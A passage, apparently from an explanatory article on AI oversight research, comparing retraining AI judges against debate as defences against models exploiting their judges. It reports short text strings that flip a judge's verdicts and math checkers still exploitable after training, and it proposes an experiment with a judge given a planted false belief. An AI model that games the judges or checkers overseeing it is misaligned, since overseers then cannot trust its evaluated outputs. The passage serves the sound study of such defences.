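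Retraining the judge to resist exploits is less certain to work. Wang cites one experiment in which retraining stopped short strings of text from flipping a judge's verdicts, and another in which more accurate mathematics checkers could still be exploited, especially after further training. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than repeatedly updating the judge as models improve, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises. They didn't update their own judge, so they haven't compared the two approaches or combined them.

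None of these experiments trained debaters with all four kinds of judge and compared the results. Setting verdicts by hand suggests a way to do this. Researchers could give a judge a false belief about one kind of fact, such as that libraries never remove functions, and train copies of the same debaters under each of the four rules. They would then ask the trained models about libraries not used in training, and count how often the models repeat the false belief and how often they invent a function that never existed.
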